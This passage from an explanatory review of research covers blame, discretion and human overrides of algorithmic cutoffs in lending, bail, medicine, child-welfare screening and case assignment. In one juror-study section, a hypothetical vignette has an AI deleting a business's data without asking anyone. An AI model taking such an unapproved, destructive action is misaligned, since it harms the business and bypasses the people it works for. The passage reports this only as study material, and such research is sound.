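These results make sense together if jurors give doctors credit both for following normal practice and for agreeing with the AI. A doctor who accepts advice to give standard care gets both kinds of credit, and one who rejects it gets neither. If the AI recommends something unusual, the doctor has to choose between following it and following normal practice, and neither choice is clearly safer. A bank's reviewer may be worse off than the doctor, because the cutoff is both the machine's advice and the bank's normal practice, so he departs from both when he overrides it.

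In a study by Bernstein and colleagues (2025) in the journal *NEJM AI*, mock jurors read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. They sided with the patient more often when an AI had flagged the abnormality than when the AI had missed it too. The radiologist's mistake was the same, but the AI's warning made it look easier to avoid. Similarly, a reviewer who approves a loan despite a low score could be blamed more if the borrower defaults.

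### When jurors can't blame the AI

Those jurors judged only the doctor. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) let mock jurors blame the AI as well, then removed that option. Each of their 199 American participants read two of four stories about harm involving generative AI. In one, a scammer fakes a kidnapping with a voice cloned from a woman's TikTok videos, and the victim doesn't check whether the kidnapping is real. In another, an AI deletes a business's data without asking anyone.

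Participants divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Participants did so in 37 to 40 percent of answers about stories where the company had contributed to the harm, and in 10 to 16 percent where it hadn't. One participant gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for deleting data and the company none, reasoning that the company wasn't directly involved. Another blamed the AI but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

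Joo found that people blamed an AI more when they saw more of a mind in it. Nguyen and colleagues found a weak link at best, with correlations of about 0.1 that could easily be due to chance. But their measure was different from Joo's, because they asked how much of a mind participants saw in the AI systems they use every day, not in the AI in the story.

Three participants who read about a leaked manuscript gave the same first answer, assigning 15 percent of the fault to the AI, but they later changed that share in different ways.

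| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second answer, participant A | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Participant A moved all the AI's fault to the company. Participant B increased everyone's share in proportion. Participant C moved fault to the victim and the user, and reduced the company's share.

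Whether participant B shifted blame unfairly depends on who should answer for an AI. The law makes employers answer for their employees. In one Pennsylvania case, the jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer, and the court added the two and treated the employer as 64 percent at fault. If a company should answer for its AI in the same way, all 15 points belong to the company, and participant B moved eight of them to the wrong people. By this standard, fault shifted unfairly to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, or 73 percent. If it is fair to raise everyone's share in proportion, participant B did nothing wrong, and fault shifted unfairly in 26 of 95 answers, or 27 percent.

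The lower figure is better evidence that people single out the individuals involved for blame, since the higher one also counts people who kept the shares in proportion. Even the lower figure may include some noise, because people often answer a little differently when asked the same question twice, and the researchers could count a shift of less than two points as a leak.

These shifts can cost victims a lot of money. If the loss were $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share of the fault, the victim would receive $15,000 less under participant C's second answer than under the first. Under a stricter rule called contributory negligence, a victim with any fault gets nothing.

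None of the four stories included an official reviewing a score, so the study can't show how much people would blame a loan officer. The user in those stories is the closest equivalent to one. People who can't blame the model might also blame the applicant, for example by deciding that the seasonal worker should have explained her winter income better.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2026 Colorado law, which replaced the state's AI Act, under which courts decide how much of the fault belongs to a system's developer and how much to its deployer. The rule covers discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced. For example, if a biased scoring model led a bank to refuse loans, the software company and the bank would share the fault.

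### The nearest human takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The nearest human shields the technology and the people who built it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

A reviewer fits the description if he gets more blame than his control over the decision justifies. For example, a bank might expect him to approve hundreds of recommendations a day and then blame him for one bad refusal. But if he ignored an employer's letter in the file, the description doesn't fit, because he could easily have prevented the error. Awad and Levine found extra blame for human drivers in shared-control cars, which is some evidence that people are blamed out of proportion to their control, although the effect was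 small in their largest sample.

People may also take the blame voluntarily. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants imagined a person processing bank loans in a team with either a human colleague or an AI. The team did something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, but the story didn't reveal which member was at fault. Participants then rated the person's responsibility on a 100-point scale.

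In every study, participants assigned the person 7 to 14 points more of the responsibility when the teammate was an AI. In some studies participants imagined being that person, and the last study compared the two points of view.

| | Human teammate | AI teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Rating one's own responsibility | 45.3 | 55.6 |
| Rating another person's responsibility | 55.1 | 64.1 |

Nyilasy and colleagues were surprised that people accepted extra responsibility for an error they had no reason to think was theirs, since people usually make excuses for themselves. Participants still held themselves less responsible than they held others, by nine or ten points. Having an AI teammate raised responsibility ratings by about the same amount, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

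The researchers think people see an AI as having little autonomy because it works within limits set by others, so the human teammate seems like the one who could have questioned the decision. Their measure of autonomy helped to explain the result, but their measure of how much of a mind people saw in the AI did not. Srinivasan and Abi's explanation for lower blame relied on mind perception instead.

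These studies were not preregistered, and accepting responsibility has no consequences in an imaginary bank. A real loan officer who could lose her job might be much quicker to blame the software.

### Hiding behind a machine

*Hiding Behind Machines*, a laboratory experiment in which players relied on either another player or an algorithm, concluded that delegating to an artificial agent may help people evade punishment. This suggests that people do not always blame the nearest human.

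The result is different when people take a machine's advice but make the choice themselves. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had real decision-makers choose between behaving selfishly and helping someone else. Some first read advice, written by an AI or a person, that encouraged one choice or the other. Evaluators could then spend some of their own money to punish the decision-makers.

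Evaluators punished a selfish choice less if the decision-maker had received selfish advice than if she had received none, and more if she had ignored advice to be generous. Similarly, a reviewer's bad decision looks worse if he rejected good advice to make it. The comparison is imperfect because a selfish choice is deliberate, while a reviewer who approves a bad loan has usually just made a mistake.

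Evaluators held selfish decision-makers more responsible for following an AI's advice than for following a person's, which agrees with the loan-team studies. But whether the advice came from an AI or a person made no detectable difference to the punishment. An AI's recommendation therefore seems to protect decision-makers from punishment about as much as a colleague's does.

The two experiments' results may differ because people who delegate a decision give it up, while people who take advice can still reject it. A reviewer who can override the software is closer to someone taking advice. An institution that lets its software decide everything may avoid blame more easily than one that keeps a reviewer.

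People don't seem especially keen to use machines to avoid blame. In *Blame the Machine?*, Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) asked 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany to decide whether an algorithm should handle promotions or dismissals. They expected participants to delegate dismissals more often than promotions, because dismissing staff is unpleasant. Participants did so somewhat, but this depended heavily on whether they had been able to test the algorithm first and on how much they trusted human and machine forecasts. Their reluctance to use an algorithm at all outweighed their wish to avoid blame.

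Leib and colleagues also cite research by Aschauer and colleagues (2023) in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred advice from people to advice from algorithms. That would make sense if they thought a colleague could share the blame and software couldn't. But people made these choices in experiments, where they didn't have to worry about angering an employer or losing an election.

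### Bail judges in Kentucky

Kentucky's judges face elections. Albright used the state's June 2011 recommendation of leniency for low- and moderate-risk defendants to test whether a recommendation influences judges by informing them or by changing the consequences they face for a mistake.

In her model, a judge compares the harm he can expect to himself from two decisions. If he sets money bail, the defendant may be unable to pay it and have to stay in jail, which does the judge some harm. If he doesn't set it, he is harmed only if the defendant misses court or is arrested again, because the public then sees a mistake and blames him.

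A made-up example shows how a recommendation can change a judge's decision. Suppose he counts jailing a defendant as a loss of 1, and money bail has a 50 percent chance of keeping her in jail, so its expected loss is 0.5. He counts being blamed for a bad release as a loss of 5 and thinks there is a 12 percent chance that she will miss court or reoffend. The expected loss from leniency is 0.6, so he sets money bail. If the legislature recommends leniency, he could share the blame with it, and the loss from a bad release falls to 4. The expected loss from leniency drops to 0.48, so he releases her without money bail, although he still puts her risk at 12 percent.

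Kentucky judges could already learn each defendant's risk level, so the recommendations should not have changed their decisions if recommendations only conveyed predictions. If recommendations reduce the blame judges face, judges should have become more lenient towards low- and moderate-risk defendants but not towards high-risk ones, for whom there was no recommendation.

Albright examined the first bail decision in about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013. A court officer described each case to a judge over the phone, and the judge decided within a few minutes. To override the recommendation, a judge only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk". The same law also required police to stop arresting people for some minor offences, so she left those offences out to keep the cases comparable.

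Before the reform, judges set no money bail for 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Compared with the trend for high-risk defendants, the reform raised that share by about 15 percentage points, or roughly half. Judges still set money bail for about half of the people the law recommended releasing without it, so any protection from blame the recommendation gave them had limits.

Comparing defendants close to the cutoff gives a more precise estimate. After the reform, those who scored just below 14 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above. The recommendation can't explain the whole gap, because judges also heard "moderate" for the lower-scoring group and "high" for the higher-scoring group, and more of the higher-scoring group had felony convictions. Those differences already existed before the reform, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting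 that earlier gap leaves about 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40 percent over the 16 percent of defendants scoring 14 who avoided money bail.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, and that change could have produced this result. To allow for this, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already been using the labels in about 80 percent of cases. Correcting for the other 20 percent reduces the effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is the source of her estimate of 30 to 40 percent.

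She also looked at people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges had little need of an algorithm to see that these defendants were low risk, yet the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. This is hard to explain if the recommendation only gave judges information.

It is less clear that judges were trying to avoid blame. They may have respected the legislature's view that Kentucky was jailing too many people, or found it easier to follow the recommendation than to give a reason for departing from it. Either motive would also have made them more lenient toward exactly the defendants the recommendation covered. Albright says only that the results are consistent with her account, and the court records contain no measure of what judges feared.

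She gives examples of officials who talk about recommendations this way. Judges in New York told courts that they had released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill, partly because the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment. A school therapist said it was hard to let someone go when an algorithm had rated them high risk. These cases suggest that officials are more exposed to blame when they depart from a recommendation than when they follow it, but they are anecdotes, and the New York judges were describing a legal requirement.

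After Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory, judges' bail decisions became much more lenient, but the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63 to 67 percent, according to the American Constitution Society (2018), a US legal organisation. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. These figures are consistent with Albright's findings, because she counted decisions to set no money bail, and many defendants who had to pay bail did so and went home.

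In a March 2024 version of the study, Albright found that the recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants. The two groups together made up nearly all the cases. Before the reform, judges had been about equally lenient towards Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores. The reform raised the share who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. The gap also appeared between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

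Most of the racial difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, not because individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently. When Albright accounted for how each judge responded to the recommendation, the difference shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less political cover in more racially mixed counties. This is a guess, since those counties could differ in many other ways, including how much crime they have and how harsh their judges already were. The findings on race are less secure than the main result, because the April 2025 version of the study leaves them out and Albright still listed the study as under revision for an economics journal in December 2025. If they hold up, Kentucky ended up with a new racial gap even though it gave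 every judge the same recommendation for the same score.

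## The case for letting people make exceptions to a cutoff

A reviewer who protects himself by following every recommendation adds nothing to the algorithm. Institutions let reviewers override it because a cutoff puts some people on the wrong side, and a reviewer may be able to tell which ones. Philosophers made this argument about general laws long before banks began scoring applicants, and simple arithmetic can quantify it. It is harder to determine whether real reviewers know enough to choose the right exceptions.

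### Equity as a correction of law

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle notes that people praise both justice and equity, though the two sometimes recommend different things. By equity he means the fairness of someone who doesn't insist on the letter of the law. He concludes that equity is a kind of justice that corrects the legal kind. Laws have to be general, but on some matters no general statement is right every time, so lawmakers write down what is right in most cases, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle doesn't blame them, because he thinks the difficulty lies in the variety of human affairs. When the general rule is wrong for a particular case, he thinks it is right to decide as the lawmaker would have done if he had been there. He compares such a decision to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

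A cutoff is a general rule of this kind. The bank set it to find people who will repay, knowing that some people below the cutoff would repay too. If the scorecard's designers had known about the new job of the woman who scored 197, they would presumably have wanted the bank to lend to her. But the same test restricts the reviewer. He can't approve her just because he likes her or thinks the bank is too cautious, since he would then be replacing the bank's policy with his own.

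Aristotle's test supports harsh overrides as well as lenient ones. If an applicant scores 204 but her story makes no sense, the designers would presumably have wanted the reviewer to refuse her. The case for leniency comes from another part of the chapter, where Aristotle describes an equitable person as someone who takes less than his share even when the law is on his side. A creditor who does this is generous because he gives up his own money, but it is less clearly a virtue for an employee to give up the bank's.

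Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards, whose content a court settles afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard. In a bank, the cutoff is a rule, and an instruction to approve anyone who seems a sound risk is a standard. Writing a good rule takes effort once, while a standard takes effort every time somebody applies it, so rules suit common situations and standards suit rare ones. People can also find out in advance what a rule requires, so Kaplow expects rules to influence their behaviour more.

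Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate question. This matters for cutoffs because a crude one may need a better formula rather than a reviewer. In the earlier example of an algorithm that wrongly refused seasonal workers, the bank could change how the formula treats a winter without wages. It would still have a rule, but a more detailed one. A reviewer is worth having for circumstances that are too rare or too varied to write down beforehand, such as a job offer or a lawsuit with an innocent explanation. A review band applies a rule to most applicants and a standard to those near the cutoff.

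### A right to be an exception

Equity and standards both concern what a good decision-maker should do. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, go further on behalf of the person affected, arguing that a decision-maker has no right to presume that a rule suits him, however accurate the rule is on average. She must first take reasonable care to rule out that he is an exception. A quick look is enough when little is at stake, but if the decision could do serious harm, she should presume that he is an exception until she is confident that he isn't.

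In their account, how much care is enough depends on three things. One is individualization, meaning how much of a person's circumstances the rule considers. Adding inputs usually helps, but most models can use only the kinds of information they were trained on, while a judge who learns that a defendant has children to support can consider it at once. More inputs can also make a prediction worse. Some medical models work by finding past patients who resemble the current one, and a more detailed description matches fewer of them.

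The second is uncertainty, some of which would remain however much information we had. A student's results at college will depend partly on whom she befriends and whether she takes a part-time job, and none of this has happened when the college decides whether to admit her. The third is the harm the decision could do. Cen and Raghavan imagine an official deciding whether to lock up a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will commit murder. Even a rule that used every fact available at birth couldn't justify locking the child up, because too much of the child's life is still unknown.

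A person can invoke this right without proving that the rule made a mistake. A jailed defendant can't show that he would have come to court if released, just as a refused borrower can't show that she would have repaid. But the defendant can still ask whether the judge had good enough grounds to treat him as a typical case.

Cen and Raghavan's main precedent comes from American sentencing. In 1976 the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences in *Woodson v. North Carolina*, and required courts to consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime. In 2012 it extended this reasoning to life sentences without parole for juveniles. Mandatory sentences were meant to make punishment more consistent, but they didn't get rid of discretion. Some juries refused to convict murderers because a conviction meant an automatic death sentence. Prosecutors gained power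 because they could obtain guilty pleas by threatening charges that carried a heavy minimum sentence. If people will make exceptions anyway, it seems better to give the job to a named official who has to write down a reason than to leave it to jurors and prosecutors acting out of public view.

The right is still a proposal, and it works best when only one of the possible decisions does serious harm. Jailing a defendant harms him, but releasing him may endanger someone else, so telling a judge to avoid harm when she is uncertain doesn't settle what she should do. The right also doesn't guarantee that human review will help. Cen and Raghavan note that a rule may fit someone badly because the model is too simple, the training data include too few people like her, or the population has changed since the designers collected the data. A reviewer who phones an employer can supply a missing fact,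 but he won't learn from the call that the model is out of date.

### What an exception costs and what it earns

To illustrate the economic argument with simpler figures than those used earlier, suppose a bank earns 1 unit on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 4 on a default. If the probability of repayment is p, the expected gain from lending is p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4. This is zero when p is 0.8, so the bank sets its cutoff there.

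If 100 applicants just below the cutoff have an average repayment probability of 0.775, lending to one of them at random loses 0.125 units on average. If the reviewer approved 20 of them at random, the bank would lose 2.5 units on average, less than the cost of a single default.

Suppose instead that 20 of the 100 have a 0.9 chance of repaying, for reasons that don't appear in their scores, and that the reviewer knows which 20 they are. Each of these loans earns an average of 0.5 units, so approving all 20 earns an average of 10 units, whereas making exceptions at random near the cutoff loses a little money.

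The reviewer doesn't have to be right every time. The whole group averages 0.775, so the other 80 applicants must average about 0.744, and approving one of them loses about 0.28 units. The table shows the bank's expected result when only some of the 20 people the reviewer approves are good prospects.

| Good prospects among the 20 approved | Expected result for the bank |
|---|---|
| 4 (what random choice would give) | −2.5 |
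| 8 | +0.6 |
| 12 | +3.8 |
| 20 | +10 |

The bank comes out ahead if at least eight of the 20 people he approves are good prospects, even though the other 12 are worse risks than the average applicant in the group. To find those eight, he has to do about twice as well as chance.

Exceptions get more expensive further from the cutoff. Among applicants with an average repayment probability of 0.5, approving 20 at random would lose 30 units, 12 times as much as at 0.775. The reviewer would also need much stronger evidence. A better-paid job might reasonably raise his estimate from 0.775 to 0.85, but few single facts could raise it from 0.5 to above 0.8. This is a good reason to limit human review to a band around the cutoff and leave the rest to the algorithm.

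By the same arithmetic, if the applicants just above the cutoff average 0.825, refusing 20 of them at random also costs the bank 2.5 units, though the bank never sees this loss.

These calculations leave out the cost of the reviewer's time and the loan's value to the borrower. They also assume that the reviewer has useful private information, which real reviewers may not have.

### What lenders learn about borrowers

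The best test of this in lending is a randomised experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*. It involved 428 companies that supply goods to other businesses on trade credit, which lets the buyers pay later. All of the companies used an online platform that scored their customers and recommended a credit limit for each. The researchers gave a random half of the companies a new slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, and told them to use it to add their own expertise and private information. The others kept the platform as it was.

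The suppliers with the slider moved further from the model's recommendations, and afterwards their customers paid better and had better credit scores than the other suppliers' customers. But the improvement in credit risk came only from private firms with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. Extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms with social media accounts. This is what one would expect if the benefit comes from private information, because a person has little to add when a model can collect plenty of data about a firm.

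Discretion made credit risk worse among customers that several suppliers were competing for, but the suppliers with the slider later received more orders. They may have deliberately accepted more risk to win business, so an override can look like an error by the model's measure and still be what the company wants. The results therefore depend on the measure. Costello and colleagues judged credit decisions by later payment behaviour and later credit scores, and a credit score is only an estimate.

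Suppliers without the slider could still depart somewhat from the recommendations, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. It was also short, and it concerned the size of a credit limit, which can change gradually, while a cutoff gives a yes or a no. Suppliers with the slider did not extend more credit overall. They raised limits for some customers and lowered them for others, so the experiment supports letting people adjust limits in both directions, not only upward. The paper discloses that one of the researchers sat on the platform's advisory board.

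Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a lender in China's Zhejiang province that used an AI system, without human reviewers, to handle all its small-business loan applications from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then brought loan officers back, partly because regulators had capped its interest rate at 24 percent, so it could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults. It also wanted to reach a wider range of small businesses, for which information that is hard to quantify presumably mattered more.

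Under the new arrangement, the AI system recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The lender then randomly assigns the application to a loan officer, who usually talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. For loans approved in 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the profit on the officer's terms with an estimate of the profit on the AI's terms. The officers did better on average, mostly because they chose different loan amounts. But results varied widely from loan to loan, with a standard deviation of about 6 percent of the money lent.

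Officers had to record their reasons, so the researchers could see which kinds of information went with better results. Officers added more profit when their notes discussed the prospects of the business, said that relatives would support the borrower, or explained a lawsuit or an odd pattern in the cash flow. Each of these went with a gain of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 percent of the amount lent.

Other circumstances also reduced the value that officers added, some of them by more. Officers did worse with borrowers from their own home town, and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues and needed to catch up. These and similar conflicts of interest were associated with losses of about 0.6 to 1 percent of the amount lent. Officers also did worse at the busiest hours and around national holidays, when they were probably tired, and when they asked for figures that the AI had already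 processed. These losses were as high as about 1.4 percent.

In July 2024 the lender began explicitly counting loan quality, including defaults, when it evaluated officers. This made the officers' private knowledge more valuable and their conflicts of interest less costly, but it also increased the losses linked to tiredness and algorithm aversion.

The profit on the AI's terms is hypothetical, because nobody can observe how a borrower would have behaved with a different loan. The sample also includes only approved loans, so it leaves out both the profit officers lost by rejecting people who would have repaid and the losses they avoided by rejecting people who would have defaulted. The findings about officers' notes are correlations, and a promising business may have given officers both more to write about and more profit. Still, the study comes closest to the case of the reviewer who phones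 an applicant's employer, and the officers' half-hour conversations seem to have helped on average.

### When the score itself is wrong

A reviewer can also be useful if the software breaks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that the child would be taken from home or that someone would report the family again. When the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the tool marked the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

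The county later discovered that the software had been reading some records as zero when they weren't, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to study whether workers followed wrong scores, since showing them false scores on purpose would have been unethical.

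Workers investigated 66 percent of the reports that the tool marked as mandatory, but 57 percent of those it had marked by mistake. The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Workers were about equally likely to investigate a report that should have been mandatory, whatever score they saw.

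De-Arteaga and colleagues judged the quality of these decisions by what happened after a social worker visited the family. Among investigated families in the same range of displayed scores, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and for 15 percent of the others. This suggests that the call workers had picked out families with real problems. But opening a case is another official's judgement, not proof that a child was in danger. The comparison also leaves out the children whose reports the call workers closed.

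This is good evidence that people can guard against a malfunction, but weaker evidence that they can improve on a working model. The researchers counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the same model would have produced with the right data. Workers could still look up that data in the county's records, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. Someone hired later, who had always had a score, might not have checked the records.

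Most of the corrections were also harsh from the parents' point of view, since they led to investigations that the displayed score did not warrant. The evidence for lenient corrections is that families marked by mistake were investigated less often, but more than half of them were still investigated. Outside the highest scores, workers showed no such clear tendency to discount a score that was too high. That may be reasonable at a hotline, where missing an abused child is worse than making an unnecessary visit, but it doesn't support the argument that reviewers will protect people whom an algorithm treats too severely.

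A later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, found that racial and economic disparities were substantially smaller in the workers' decisions than they would have been if the county had followed the algorithm alone. Introducing the tool had not changed the existing disparities.

### Assigning cases in Peru

Peru's environmental enforcement agency did the opposite of the Chinese lender and removed people's discretion. Its managers had always decided which legal analyst would prepare each case against a firm that may have broken environmental rules. In 2023 the agency built an algorithm to assign the cases instead, to clear a backlog and share the work more evenly. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes how the agency randomly divided 95 analysts, with 1,405 cases, into one group that got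 cases from a manager and another that got them from the algorithm.

Analysts assigned by managers finished about 44 percent of their cases by the end of the year. Automated assignment lowered that rate by about 5 percentage points. The researchers found no difference in fines or in how often firms appealed, so the analysts assigned by managers don't seem to have finished more cases by doing worse work.

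The likely reason is that managers knew which analysts could handle hard cases. When managers assigned the cases, analysts with more legal experience were 15 percentage points more likely than others to receive a complex one. When the algorithm assigned them, the difference was three points and could have been due to chance. Complex cases also seem to account for most of the delay, although a similar test in the same paper found no significant difference between complex and simple cases.

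The main result is uncertain. The 5-point fall is statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and without adjustments for the types of case and analyst, it is slightly smaller and not significant. The experiment may also have overstated how well managers perform, because the algorithm handled some of the analysts and left them fewer than usual to think about.

No one in the Peru experiment overrode a cutoff either. The managers matched workers to tasks, and a better result meant finishing on time. The agency already had records of each analyst's experience, so it could have set the algorithm to assign complex cases to experienced analysts. To that extent, the experiment supports a more detailed rule as much as it supports discretion, which is the distinction Kaplow draws.

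In a second part of the experiment, the agency displayed the algorithm's suggested completion dates on a random selection of cases, and analysts were about 4 percentage points more likely to finish those cases on time. The benefit appeared mainly where managers had assigned the work, so the algorithm seems to have helped more when it advised people than when it replaced them.

### Advising students at Georgia State

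Georgia State University used software to identify students at risk of falling behind and let its advisers decide how to help them. One student had a medical condition that made it hard to walk long distances. The adviser arranged a timetable with classrooms close together, and the student earned high grades that term. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) cite the student's condition as an example of information that no algorithm had, and try to measure how often advisers used such information.

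The university had already run a randomised trial in which about half of 1,037 new students got intensive advising from a small group of specially trained advisers. After four years, these students had higher grades and more course credits than the others, and after six years more of them had graduated. The trial couldn't separate the effect of the advisers from that of the software, because the same students got both.

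Schechtman and colleagues therefore examined the advisers' records. They paired students whose enrollment data were nearly identical, with similar school grades, test scores and family finances. Then they created many imaginary datasets by swapping the advisers' actions within randomly chosen pairs. The real actions should predict students' results better than the swapped ones only if the advisers were using information beyond the enrollment data, their actions affected the results, or both.

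Five of the 20 kinds of action narrowly passed this test. Those five made up 67 percent of the advisers' actions, so the researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the actions were "potentially" well aimed at the student's particular needs. But an action can pass the test without being well aimed. For example, students who ask for help with next term's timetable already plan to come back, so advising on timetables will predict that they return even if the advice is useless.

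Three of the five actions were associated with lower grades. The researchers think this is because advisers were reaching students whose troubles didn't appear in the records, and the advisers' written notes often mention money problems and personal circumstances. But bad advice would produce the same pattern. Schechtman and colleagues prove mathematically that it's impossible to tell an expert adviser from one who merely looks like an expert using records of this kind, however much data a university collects.

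The test also sets a low standard for the algorithm. The original risk scores were no longer available, so the researchers used what the university knew about students when they enrolled. An adviser who looked at last term's grades would seem to have private information, though software could use those grades too. The measures of success, a high grade average that term and enrolment in the next, were also short-term. Advisers' actions in the first year did not detectably predict whether students had stayed enrolled or graduated by the end of their fourth year.

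Ten other institutions took part in the same trial, and none saw a significant benefit from the programme. Georgia State may have had better advisers, but its students or how closely it followed the plan could also explain the difference.

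## The case for holding to the algorithm's decision

Exceptions only help if reviewers choose them well. In the earlier lending example, a reviewer had to find good prospects about twice as often as chance for his lenient overrides to break even. The main argument against softening cutoffs is that most reviewers can't choose that well, and that their overrides bring back the inconsistency and bias the algorithm was meant to remove.

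Suppose two women each score 197 on a credit application, below the bank's cutoff, and each is about to start a better job. If the bank held to its cutoff, it would refuse both, which is hard on them but equal. With human review, the result depends on which reviewer each woman gets, because one reviewer phones the applicant's employer and the other doesn't.

Differences like this can be large in courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, cites studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme variation between judges even though courts assigned the cases at random. It also describes a study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) that compared bail judges with a machine-learning model. The judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk. In simulations,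 the model could cut misconduct by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing misconduct.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions, and it did better than the judges. Such a model reproduces the judges' habits, good and bad, but applies them the same way every time, so much of the improvement probably came from consistency alone. The judges had never seen either model, however, so the study can't show what happens when a judge can override an algorithm's advice.

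### Overriding a bail algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who did have that power. The data cover 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a new arrest and one for the risk of missing court. It recommended jail for the roughly 16 percent of defendants who scored 6 for new arrests, and release for everyone else. Misconduct meant either a missed court date or a new arrest.

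Judges overrode 18 percent of the recommendations. They released 54 percent of the defendants the algorithm recommended jailing and jailed 12 percent of those it recommended releasing. Because most defendants had low scores, the harsh overrides slightly outnumbered the lenient ones, so discretion did not make this court more lenient overall.

To evaluate the overrides, Angelova and colleagues had to separate a judge's skill from her leniency. A judge who puts more value on liberty may see more misconduct because she releases more people. They therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, they compare her decisions with releasing the 80 who have the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but uses a different cutoff, would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm in this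 comparison.

The harder problem is that nobody can see how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Suppose the judge and the algorithm agree on 70 of the 80 defendants to release. The court knows whether the judge's other ten misbehaved, because they were released, but not whether the algorithm's other ten would have, because they were jailed. This is called the selection problem. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 percent, depending on whether the researchers assumed that all the jailed defendants would have misbehaved or that all would have behaved well.

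Angelova and colleagues solved this problem using the court's rota. Defendants were assigned to judges by shift, and the assignment was close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. The judges therefore saw similar defendants, but they released different shares of them. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent. The line's height at that point estimates the misconduct rate if everyone were released. They repeated this for defendants below each of a series of scores, which gave them the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at each release rate.

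| Group released | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|
| Defendants the judges actually released | 15.9% |
| Everyone (estimate) | 14.7% |
| Everyone the algorithm recommended releasing (estimate) | 13.8% |

At the judges' own release rates, their discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same main findings in the version now listed by the *Review of Economic Studies*.

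The finding that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm is fairly solid. Judges might care more about violence than about missed court dates, but the figure hardly changed when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the most favourable outcome for the judges beyond that, the share was still at least 87 percent.

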